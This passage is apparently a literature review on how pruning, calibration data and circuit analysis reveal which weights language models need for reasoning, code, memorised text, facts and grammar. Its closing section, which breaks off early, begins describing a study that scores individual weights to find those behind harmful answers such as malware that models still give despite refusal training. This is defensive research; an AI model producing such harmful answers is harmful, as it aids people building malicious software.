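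The math solutions also helped preserve code. At 50% sparsity under SparseGPT, the 14-billion-weight model scored 29.5% on a programming test when pruned with C4 and 48.1% when pruned with the weighted math solutions, while the dense model scored 52.2%. This resembles the effect of MetaMath on Llama. Nguyen and colleagues had no set of code solutions to compare, so their results can show that the two skills share something but not how much preserving one harms the other.

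In *Think Before You Prune*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) removed whole attention heads and groups of neurons. When they calibrated on C4, Qwen3-8B scored below 10% on GSM8K at 30% sparsity, compared with 96.7% for the dense model. Their method rates each part by the gradient of the loss on the model's own solutions, and has the model write new solutions as pruning proceeds. At 40% sparsity, the model pruned this way scored 81.3%, compared with 14.4% for the best existing method they tested. Without the new solutions, it scored 65.1%.

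Wang and colleagues report that matched text helps gradient-based pruning far more than it helps Wanda, which seems to conflict with the large gains under Wanda in *OBC-Prune*. But they removed whole heads and channels rather than single weights, which leaves Wanda much less freedom. At 40% sparsity, Wanda nearly destroyed their model whatever text it used.

In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of each of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason. When they used general text both to choose what to remove and to retrain the model afterwards, the model kept its easier skills but scored near zero on hard tasks. Using the model's own training data for both steps preserved the easier and harder skills, so the benefit may come from either step.

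Even with the same sample text, the scoring rule can also determine which skill suffers. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, protected the weights of attention heads whose removal raised the loss on reasoning problems. At 20% sparsity, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge with this method and 43.9% with Wanda, but Wanda did better on GSM8K, with 72.1% against 65.4%. The GSM8K comparison is weak evidence, because Wanda scored only 59.5% there at 10% sparsity, and removing more weights should not have improved the score.

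The first three of these groups agree that ordinary web text is a poor sample to use when pruning a reasoning model, but there are exceptions. When Nguyen and colleagues used Wanda to prune a seven-billion-weight model to 40% sparsity, it scored 70.2% with web text from C4 as the sample and only 63.4% with its own unfiltered reasoning.

### How far the masks themselves differ

Xu and colleagues did not measure the overlap between their masks, so the size of the trade-off doesn't show how many weights differ between them. A few important weights might account for it. *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning* (2025) describes a suitable comparison for individual weights, which computes the Jaccard distance (1 minus the IoU) between masks in each layer for texts from the same domain and from different domains. Applying it to code and math masks would also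 show how much masks for the same task differ, a baseline that performance figures don't provide.

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) directly measures how calibration text affects the pruning of larger units, the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many of these separate feedforward blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. The paper compares the experts removed from three models when the calibration text is general with those removed when it comes from GSM8K. At 50% sparsity, switching between the two kinds of text replaced about a third of the removed experts. Drawing a new sample of the same kind of text had only a fifth to a sixth of that effect.

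Two random choices of half the experts would differ in half their members on average, giving an IoU of about 0.33. The two masks have an IoU of about 0.5, so they are more alike than chance, but far less alike than masks from repeated samples of one text would be. When pruning removed only a quarter of the experts, changing the text replaced 39% to 56% of the removed experts, compared with 75% expected by chance. This is good evidence of partial overlap, at least for experts. Routing tokens to different experts may make them more specialised than Llama's individual weights.

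The choice of experts to prune can affect code as much as the choice of weights. *AIMER* (2026) reports that pruning half the experts in the ERNIE model left an average code score of 1.2% when the sample text was C4, 45.7% when it was programming examples and 43.4% when it was an equal mix. Multiple-choice scores stayed between 57.7% and 59.2%, so, as with Llama, multiple-choice tests alone would have revealed almost none of the damage.

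Web text sometimes works well for calibration. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), a model calibrated on C4, a web text dataset, scored 38.9% on MathQA, slightly below the 40.8% of one calibrated on math text. It did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 61.7% against 58.5%. Both tests are multiple-choice, and both pruned versions scored above the baseline, so pruning had removed little ability that better calibration text could have preserved.

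*What We Keep of What We Forget* also uses separate calibration texts to choose which experts to remove and to fit a simple replacement for them. In the OLMoE model at 50% sparsity, changing the text used to choose the experts moved average accuracy over nine tasks by at most 2.6 points, and in some combinations by almost nothing. That is small compared with the changes in code and math on Llama and Qwen, but the average could hide opposite changes in different skills, as an average did for Xu and colleagues.

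## Memorised text, facts and arithmetic: weights that barely affect average loss

A language model's average loss hardly depends on the weights it needs only for rare text, such as a particular quotation or the name of one company's chief executive.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this to look for memorised text. They ranked the components of a model's weight matrices by their effect on the average loss, removed the lowest-ranked ones and tested which skills remained.

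### Why a rarely used direction looks flat

Loss curvature measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Moving in one direction can change many weights at once in fixed proportions, for example raising one weight by as much as another is lowered. A direction is sharp if the loss rises quickly along it and flat if the loss barely rises.

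Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 3 and 1. In 9,999 of 10,000 examples both inputs equal 1, so the unit's output is 4. In the remaining example the inputs are 1 and −1, so the output is 2. Both outputs are correct, and the error is the square of any change in the output.

Changing the weights to 2 and 2 leaves the output at 4 in the common examples but lowers it from 2 to 0 in the rare one, a squared error of 4 in one example, or 0.0004 on average. Raising both original weights by 1 instead leaves the rare example's output at 2 and changes the common output from 4 to 6. The squared error is again 4, but in 9,999 examples, so the average is almost 4. The two directions are equally sharp for the examples they affect, but the first looks about 10,000 times flatter on average, even though it determines the output for the rare example.

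Earlier studies measured curvature one example at a time and found it high for memorised examples, because a slight change in the weights breaks exact recall. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the company where Merullo and colleagues work, explains that this pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. Directions used for memorisation then have lower curvature than those used by general mechanisms, because few examples use any one memorising direction while many use the same general ones.

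The small increases in error still add up. If 1,000 different examples each had a flat direction like this one, removing all 1,000 directions would raise the average error to 0.4.

### Ranking directions with K-FAC

A full description of curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or about 280 trillion for a layer with 16.8 million weights. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces them with two much smaller tables for each weight matrix. One records how the layer's inputs vary together. The other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together, where each gradient measures how strongly the loss depends on that output.

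The first table yields typical input patterns and the second yields output patterns, each with a strength. Pairing an input pattern with an output pattern gives one direction in the weight matrix, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along that direction as the product of the two strengths. A direction is therefore sharp if its input pattern is common and the loss depends heavily on its output pattern. Wanda also uses the size of the inputs, but it treats each input separately and ignores the effect on the loss.

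Merullo and colleagues rewrote each matrix as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. They kept enough of the sharpest directions to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the other coefficients to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. They gathered the statistics from about 20 million tokens, and needed text labelled as memorised only to choose which layers to edit and how heavily.

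Removing some directions from a real matrix changes nearly all its weights but leaves few of them at zero, because each weight is a sum of contributions from many directions. In the example above, removing the flat direction changes the weights from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2. Deleting either original weight would have changed the output in every common example. The edit therefore doesn't produce a mask, and its results can't show that any individual weight is dead.

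### What the edited model lost

The researchers collected training passages that the model could continue word for word, giving it 64 tokens and checking the next 48. They also tested famous historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The table shows OLMo-2 7B's results before and after the edit.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
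| Historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| True-or-false logic (Boolean expressions) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so it made the model's predictions noticeably worse even on average. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It barely changed for the largest city in a country, but fell by 78% of its original value for the chief executives of companies.

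The edited model seems to do worse at mathematics mainly because it makes mistakes in calculation. In one GSM8K problem, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a larger relative loss than on GSM8K.

The evidence that logic survives the edit is more mixed than the averages suggest. In one group of tests, the model had to track three, five or seven objects as people swapped them. Before the edit, it scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%, about what guessing would give, so these tests couldn't show whether the edit did any harm. The Boolean test is better evidence, as is a test of working out who is lying, where accuracy stayed at about 82% and guessing would give 50%.

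Recitation and arithmetic may also break easily just because they require exact answers. If the edited model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, it would recite only 3% of 48-token passages without error. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions may hold precise mechanisms for doing arithmetic rather than memorised sums.

General fragility doesn't fully explain why the K-FAC edit harmed arithmetic and factual recall so much, though. They also tested BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns a mask over individual weights to make a model forget chosen passages. It raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, to 23.6, but harmed these abilities less, and the model still scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on TriviaQA. But BalancedSubnet removed less of the memorised text, leaving 6% of the memorised passages and 60% of the historical quotations intact.

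Removing recitation from the larger model did not require curvature. At about the same perplexity, an edit that used no data and ranked directions only by their size in the weight matrix left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations intact. In the one-billion-weight OLMo-2, K-FAC left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the size-based edit.

These results fit nested sets of directions better than separate ones. To recall a fact, a model must process the question and produce an answer, which presumably uses the sharp, shared directions as well as some narrow ones. Fully separate sets would require directions whose removal damages logic but spares facts, and the researchers did not find any.

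### Testing the averaging explanation

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. They then calculated each layer's curvature without the K-FAC approximation. In the first layer, keeping the 45 directions of highest curvature preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs but only about 30% on the noise. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated the two.

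They also measured what share of the images contributed to each direction's curvature. In the first layer, that share was about ten times smaller at the flat end than at the sharp end, and the noise images contributed mainly to the flat end. This directly supports the averaging explanation.

The result held less well when the researchers gave 10% of the real photographs wrong labels. Correctly and wrongly labelled photographs then contributed in the same ratio at both ends. When they edited all the layers together, the sharp directions favoured the correct labels only if they had calculated the curvature from correctly labelled photographs. Separating memorised errors this way may therefore require knowing in advance which labels are wrong.

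Memorised examples can also share directions. Removing the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%.

### Recalling facts and reading them

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) had earlier found a similar divide by pruning individual weights. The study compared fact recall with in-context learning, which means using information or examples in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues pruned two OPT and two LLaMA models with SparseGPT and recorded the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the unpruned models'.

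| Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Questions with no passage | 30% to 40% |
| Questions with a passage containing the answer | 50% to 60% |
| Questions with a passage giving a made-up answer, which the model must repeat | 70% |
| Learning a rule for sorting numbers into classes from 32 examples | 60% to 70% |

Smaller dense models showed the same pattern. On questions with no passage, the 13-billion-weight OPT model was more than 5% less accurate than the 30-billion-weight one, but with a passage even the 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5% of it. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas one small mechanism can learn many different rules from a prompt. *Why Larger Models Learn More* offers related evidence from artificial tasks, where small models used their neurons for frequent or simple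 tasks and learned rare ones poorly.

The rule-learning results are weaker evidence than the results with passages. Some rules had only two classes, so guessing scores 50%. A model that fell from 65% to 62% would still be within the 5% limit, despite losing a fifth of its advantage over guessing. An OPT model with only 1.3 billion weights came within two points of the largest one on all the rule-learning tests, so these tests may not reveal much of the damage that pruning does.

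As with the Junk DNA results on small weights, nested sets could also explain why fact recall declines earlier.

The pattern only partly holds for newer models. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its score on MuSiQue, which requires combining several remembered facts, fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Its scores fell proportionally less on logic (from 79.8% to 71.6%) and reasoning about time (from 99.9% to 97.6%). But its score on competition mathematics fell proportionally more than on MuSiQue, from 65.6% to 23.3%. Calculation errors could explain some of that drop, and so could the failure to finish long answers that Nguyen and colleagues saw in pruned reasoning models.

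*UniComp* (2026) reports the opposite order, with knowledge surviving compression best and multi-step reasoning worst. Its knowledge tests are multiple-choice, which may account for much of the disagreement. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the same questions in multiple-choice and written-answer form, in nine languages, using only questions the unpruned model had answered correctly both ways. After the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights, the model could still pick the answer from a list but could no longer write it for 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones.

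In many of these cases, the correct answer had only dropped in rank. On a sample of questions, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's first-choice answers from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when the model could give ten varied answers, at least one was correct for 56.3% of the questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. So some of the drop in fact recall that Jin and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues measured may come from facts that the weights still store but the model no longer gives as its first answer.

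### Unwanted but not inert

Many users would be glad to lose memorised text, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. Goodfire quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who suggests that models might work better with less memory. He wants to keep only a "cognitive core". The results with supplied articles partly support this, since a model that can look facts up needs to store fewer of them.

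Weights that recite a passage are not dead weight, even if nobody wants the recitation, because they affect the model's output. The K-FAC edit also damaged abilities that users do want, namely arithmetic and recall of rare facts. Some recitation is useful too. Given "Double, double toil and trouble", the edited OLMo-2 repeated the phrase instead of continuing with Shakespeare's next line, though it could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution.

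The best case for calling memorisation waste comes from an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained on data with 10% of the labels wrong. Their edit cut the share of those wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The removed directions had been making the classifier worse at its main task rather than having no effect.

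Attention heads can also look useless on one measure but help the model recite memorised text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained a mask to select which of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads to keep while preserving its predictions on Wikipedia text. Removing the other 729 heads improved perplexity on that text from 10.08 to 9.16, but the number of memorised passages the model could continue fell from 5,590 to 315. They tested general performance only on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads, so other skills may also have suffered.

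Recitation didn't depend on those heads, either. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the heads that a mask excluded cut the number of recited passages from 20,000 to 4,726, and removing as many heads at random cut it to 5,365. The random removal more than doubled perplexity, while removing the excluded heads slightly lowered it. Recitation seems to depend on so many heads working together that almost any large removal disrupts it.

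## Language-task circuits and the weights they share

A language model needs some of its weights whatever the topic. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a small set of such weights by asking which ones are enough for the simplest text prediction. Other researchers have compared whole tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or recalling a capital city, to see how much they have in common.

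### Predicting a word from the one before it

A bigram prediction uses only the current token to predict the next one. After "New", for example, it gives "York" the same probability in a recipe as in a travel guide. These probabilities come from counting how often each token follows another in a large text.

Chang and Bergen froze the weights of Pythia and GPT-2 models, the largest with about a billion weights, and trained masks that removed some of the weights so that the rest reproduced the bigram probabilities. Like Csordás and colleagues, they penalised the number of weights kept, but they let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1 instead of rounding it at each step. They gradually steepened the function that produces the entries until every entry was close to 0 or 1. The masks covered everything except the normalisation layers and the embeddings, which convert tokens to numbers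 and back.

The results were checked using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights (not counting embeddings) had surprisals that correlated at 0.959 with those of the bigram probabilities. The full model's correlation was only 0.632, because it also uses text before the current token. In every model, the correlation stopped improving at about ten million weights, so larger models need a smaller share of their weights to approximate bigram predictions.

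Chang and Bergen also trained masks to reproduce the full model's predictions. For Pythia 1B, this general subnetwork kept 0.93% of the weights and contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork. That is about 41 times the 0.93% overlap expected by chance if the kept weights were spread evenly. The researchers report 15.3 times because their random masks keep as many weights in each block of the model as the trained masks do, which raises the overlap expected by chance to about 2.5%.

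The two subnetworks also do much the same thing. At high sparsity, the general subnetwork's predictions were closer to the bigram probabilities than to the full model's predictions. The 38% overlap is therefore more like an overlap between two searches for the same task than between two tasks. It is fairly low for two such searches, since the general subnetwork is over five times the size of the bigram subnetwork but lacks most of its weights. This suggests that many of the bigram subnetwork's weights may have substitutes.

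The set as a whole doesn't seem to be redundant, though. Removing it from the full model did about as much damage as removing the larger general subnetwork, and the model then repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same blocks had almost no effect. Unlike Orgad and colleagues' control, this one didn't match the magnitudes of the removed weights, so some of the damage could come from losing unusually large weights. Like Lepori and colleagues, Chang and Bergen found working subnetworks in untrained models, though these were less accurate. The damage from removal is therefore better evidence than the discovery of a working subnetwork.

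The bigram weights probably help with other predictions too. The researchers estimate that the best 500,000 weights in Pythia 1B could reach a correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 training steps, but only 0.919 after 143,000. They suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions. If so, masks for two unrelated language tasks would overlap at least in these weights.

### Finding a circuit

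*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares circuits instead of masks over weights, treating a model's attention heads and MLPs as nodes. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so an edge connects it to each of them.

The tasks consist of paired inputs that need different answers. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are", and "The key on the cabinet" needs "is". To measure one edge, a researcher could run the model on the first sentence, replace only the signal on that edge with its value for the second sentence, and see how much the model's preference for "are" falls. Doing this for every edge would take too long.

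Hanna and colleagues therefore estimated the effects using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method multiplies the change in the sending node's output by the gradient of the preference at the receiving node's input. It averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which makes the estimate more accurate. *SNIP* also multiplies a change by a gradient, but for weights.

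They then found the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Suppose the model's preference for "are" is 4 on the first sentence and −4 on the second, a difference of 8 points. When the circuit's edges carry signals from the first sentence and all other edges carry signals from the second, the preference is 2.8. The circuit has recovered 6.8 of the 8 points, so its faithfulness is 85%.

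A circuit of this kind differs from a sufficient subnetwork because the edges outside it carry signals from a nearly identical sentence instead of zeros. Information that the two sentences share, such as that a verb should come next, can still reach the output without passing through the circuit. Two tasks with separate circuits may therefore depend on many of the same weights, including those for bigram prediction.

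### Formal and functional tasks

Formal ability means getting the form of language right, and functional ability means using language to do something, such as reason or recall a fact. Some neuroscientists argue that the brain has a language network that handles grammar and word meaning but not mathematics, code or reasoning about other people. Hanna and colleagues used formal and functional tasks to test whether language models have a similar division.

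| Formal | Functional |
|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject | Working out which of two people received something |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun | Tracking which object is in which box |
| Using words such as "ever" only where grammar allows | Recalling the colour of an object just described |
| Naming a category (a rose is a flower) | Choosing an end year later than the start year |
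| Forming the plural of an invented word | Naming a country's capital |

The study covered five models with two to eight billion weights each, including Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 2B. The median intersection over union (IoU) was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, and 0.11 both for pairs of functional tasks and for pairs with one of each kind.

These values are low but well above chance. The average circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the edges, and the one for object colours contained 3.00%. Even two random circuits with 3% of the edges would have an IoU of about 0.015. The difference in size also limits the overlap, since two circuits of 0.71% and 3.00% can't have an IoU above 0.24.

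Formal tasks shared few edges with functional tasks, but hardly more with one another. If the models had a separate language module, the formal tasks would have many edges in common. The largest overlaps were between tasks with similar content. Naming a country's capital and naming the country of a capital had an IoU of 0.43, and the three tasks that track people or objects averaged 0.27.

The functional circuits only partly contain the formal ones. Most other circuits contained much of the small circuits for verb agreement and pronouns, but functional circuits contained less of those for categories and for words such as "ever". Hanna and colleagues also tested two tasks that involve no sentences, symbolic arithmetic (in Llama-3 8B only) and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal ones, so the overlap can't be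 due only to the functional tasks being written in English.

Every circuit included every MLP, and most of the edges common to all circuits connected one MLP to another, throughout the depth of the model. The researchers report that excluding this "MLP backbone" cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if at least half of every circuit were common to all of them, every pair of circuits would have an IoU of at least one third. The researchers may have excluded more than the edges common to every circuit.

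Hanna and colleagues found more evidence of a division when they ran each task with another task's circuit. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones. IoU counts every edge equally, whereas faithfulness depends more on the edges with large effects, so the formal tasks may share a few important edges. But a circuit that recovers 11% of another task's performance is a poor substitute for that task's own circuit.

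The low overlap between circuits for different formal tasks is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, partly because circuits for a single task can also overlap very little. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task and reports mean IoUs of 0.30 to 0.66 for the top 5% of edges, well above the 0.15 between different formal tasks. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes pairs of circuits for one task, found with a different method, whose edges had an IoU of only 0.04 to 0.06, less than the median for two different tasks in the comparison by Hanna and colleagues. Many edges may therefore be interchangeable.

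### Larger models and more tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) later found a much clearer division. Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The average IoU between two tasks' neurons was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Random sets of the same size would have an IoU of about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

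They also tested whether the neurons were necessary by replacing the signals of each task's selected neurons with those from the alternative version of the problem. This lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Disrupting the neurons for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in the other domains. These results are stronger evidence for partly separate sets of neurons than the overlap alone.

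The choice of tasks may make each domain look more unified than it is. The language tasks include several versions of agreement between a noun and words such as "this" and "these", and the formal reasoning tasks include the same kinds of arithmetic in digits and in words. Close variants of a task should share neurons even if the domain has no common mechanism. Comparing paired inputs also misses neurons that respond the same way to both versions of a problem, as it does when used to find circuits. The 0.1% therefore includes the neurons that help tell one answer from another but leaves out others that the domain needs.

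Circuits for different kinds of task could also look separate only because the tasks within each kind share vocabulary. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this with EAP-IG in five models of up to eight billion weights. They report similar circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". But calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression used different circuits. The circuits therefore seem to depend more on the required ability than on the words or symbols.

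They also compared finding the first operation in an arithmetic expression with finding the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. Both require working out which parts belong together, but the arithmetic circuits could not do the language task. This supports a division between grammar and arithmetic, but it doesn't show that all the formal tasks Hanna and colleagues studied use one common mechanism.

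### When 25% is chance and when 40% is

The size of a reported overlap can be almost meaningless unless we know how it was measured. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) wanted to run language models on small devices by loading only some of their MLP neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B by response strength and took the top 40%.

One study compared the top neurons from ten groups of ten prompts for each of three tasks: everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), news summarisation and translation. The average overlap between groups from the same task was 58.6% for PIQA and 69.5% for summarisation. Between tasks, the overlap was 24% to 26%. The study concluded that each task has its own set of neurons.

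The paper doesn't define its overlap measure. The chance values for sets of 40%, from the formulas given earlier, lead to two different readings.

| Meaning of "overlap" | Chance | Within a task (58.6% to 69.5%) | Between tasks (24% to 26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 25% | far above chance | at chance |
| Share of one set found in the other | 40% | above chance | well below chance |

If the figures are IoUs, knowing which neurons respond to one task doesn't help predict which respond to another. If they are shares, the tasks have fewer neurons in common than expected by chance. Either reading is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where the top 40% of neurons for the same three kinds of task overlapped by 68% to 72%. Kabakibo and colleagues take that overlap as evidence that the tasks share a stable core of neurons.

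The paper describes the two comparisons between tasks in almost the same way and doesn't explain why their results differ. Leaving out the neurons common to every task would lower the overlap in the second measurement, but the paper doesn't mention doing this. If 68% to 72% is the right figure, the tasks overlap with one another about as much as separate groups of prompts for one task do, so the comparison would give no clear evidence of task-specific neurons. Even then, the comparison is inexact, because the ten-prompt samples within a task are noisier than the 100 prompts per task behind the higher figure.

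Kabakibo and colleagues show that their ranking finds useful neurons. When they loaded the highest-ranked 70% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and used an existing method to choose which of those to compute, the model scored 11.6 on a question-answering test, compared with 0.26 when they loaded a random 70%. Loading the neurons ranked highest for a different task would test more directly whether tasks need different neurons.

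### Shared components with different connections

How much two tasks appear to share also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in Gemma-2 models, circuits made of whole components had IoUs of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks. The circuits for true-or-false logic and for working out who received something were identical. In the same paper, the overlap between circuits made of single neurons is never above 0.12.

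These results are compatible because a component counts as shared if both tasks use any part of it. Suppose an MLP has two hidden neurons, and one task uses the first while another uses the second. The tasks overlap completely when measured by component, but they share no neurons and none of the weights attached to them. An attention head that reads 4,096 numbers and compares positions using 128 has about 524,000 weights in just one of its matrices, so two tasks could use very different parts of the same head.

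Two circuits can also share components but connect them differently. The pairs of circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* had node IoUs of 0.49 to 0.67, despite sharing few edges. Part of the gap between node and edge overlap comes from the method, which penalises edges but not nodes, so even a sparse circuit can include most of the model's nodes.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models graded answers. In two of the models, different grading tasks used largely the same components but had less overlap in the edges between them. The paper also found that the top edges vary between samples of data even where the components stay the same, so some of the difference between tasks may be noise.

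Two tasks can use the same edge without using the same weights. An edge carries a list of thousands of numbers, and the receiving component multiplies each number by many weights. The information for each task may be in a different part of the list. Researchers rarely trace circuits down to single weights in ordinary models, though this becomes practical in models trained with almost all their weights at zero.

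### Copying weights between models

Circuit methods intervene on the signals inside a model, so it is hard to tell from them whether a component's own weights hold an ability or just pass on signals from elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the weights directly. They took versions of a model from before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and copied the weights of single attention heads or neurons from the later version into the earlier one.

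To measure the effect, they compared the trained model's internal signals on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it. The average difference gives a direction associated with following that instruction. Suppose the signals' similarity to this direction is 0.2 in the original model and 0.6 in the trained one. If copying one neuron's weights into the original model raises the similarity to 0.3, the copying has recovered a quarter of the gap.

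One study examined six instructions, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas and adding a title. Across all six, neurons in the early layers tended to produce a signal for the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers collected and passed it on, and neurons in later layers turned it into the required output. On the capitals task, disabling a few of these heads severely reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered much less of it than restoring the early neurons did. This suggests that the early neurons' weights hold more of what the model learned in training.

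The tasks used the same overall organisation, but their top-ranked heads and neurons were mostly different. When the researchers restored the 2,000 early neurons most important for one instruction, performance usually improved most on that instruction and less on some others. This result fits partly separate sets of neurons better than one general mechanism for following instructions.

But copying reveals only the effect of weights that differ between the two versions. If both versions already use the same weights to understand instructions, copying those weights changes nothing, so the method may miss much of what the tasks share. The researchers also left out instructions whose directions were too weak to use, so the six they kept may be unusually easy to separate.

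The choice of neurons is also less certain in larger models. Testing every neuron exactly took 20 days for the 13-billion-weight model, so the researchers screened the neurons with an estimate that took 28 seconds. The estimate multiplies each weight's change in training by its gradient. It agreed with the exact test on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the three-billion-weight model, but on only 49% in the largest model.

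### One head in different roles

The same weights can also serve different functions when the input changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which of the points A, B and C were directly linked. Keeping the facts the same, they asked in one question whether a path led from A through B to C, and in another whether A linked directly to C.

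In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct link more than doubled one early attention head's influence on a later head and reduced its influence on the model's later signals by about a fifth. The weights were the same for both questions, but a head's output depends on the signals it receives, and its effect on a later head also depends on what the later head is doing at the time.

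The researchers then left the question unchanged but added a fixed vector to the early signals in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, so that a model asked about the first fact behaved as if asked about the second, or the reverse. Both models switched their answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. Without the vector, one late attention head in each model responded mainly to the first fact. With it, the second fact's share of that head's response was 97 percentage points higher in Gemma and 92 points higher in Qwen.

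But restoring that head's original output while leaving the vector in place undid less than 2% of the change in the answer, so the switch must involve many other parts of the model.

Comparing masks could miss such a change of role, because two questions could have identical masks while the same heads read different facts. Mohapatra and Bassett measured both importance and influence in four models. When they compared only the three attention heads, the pattern of importance changed less between questions than the pattern of influence in just two of the models. Their first comparison, in which importance seemed to change less, also included a late site that accounted for nearly all the importance. Their questions are also very similar, so it is not surprising that they share heads, and the result provides little evidence about whether grammar and arithmetic would.

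## Harmful answers: a behaviour that depends on very few weights

Circuit methods usually need pairs of nearly identical prompts and a single word at which to compare the answers, so they are awkward to use on behaviours that run over many sentences. In a study released in April 2026 and later revised, Orgad and colleagues instead scored and removed individual weights to find which ones a language model needs to write a harmful answer, such as malware. Companies train their models to refuse requests for such answers, but the models can still produce them in tests.

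### Scoring every weight twice

The researchers collected harmful answers that each model had given in tests, about 400 in all. They then scored each weight using the signed version of *SNIP*'s score, which is the weight times the gradient of the loss on these answers. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answers less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

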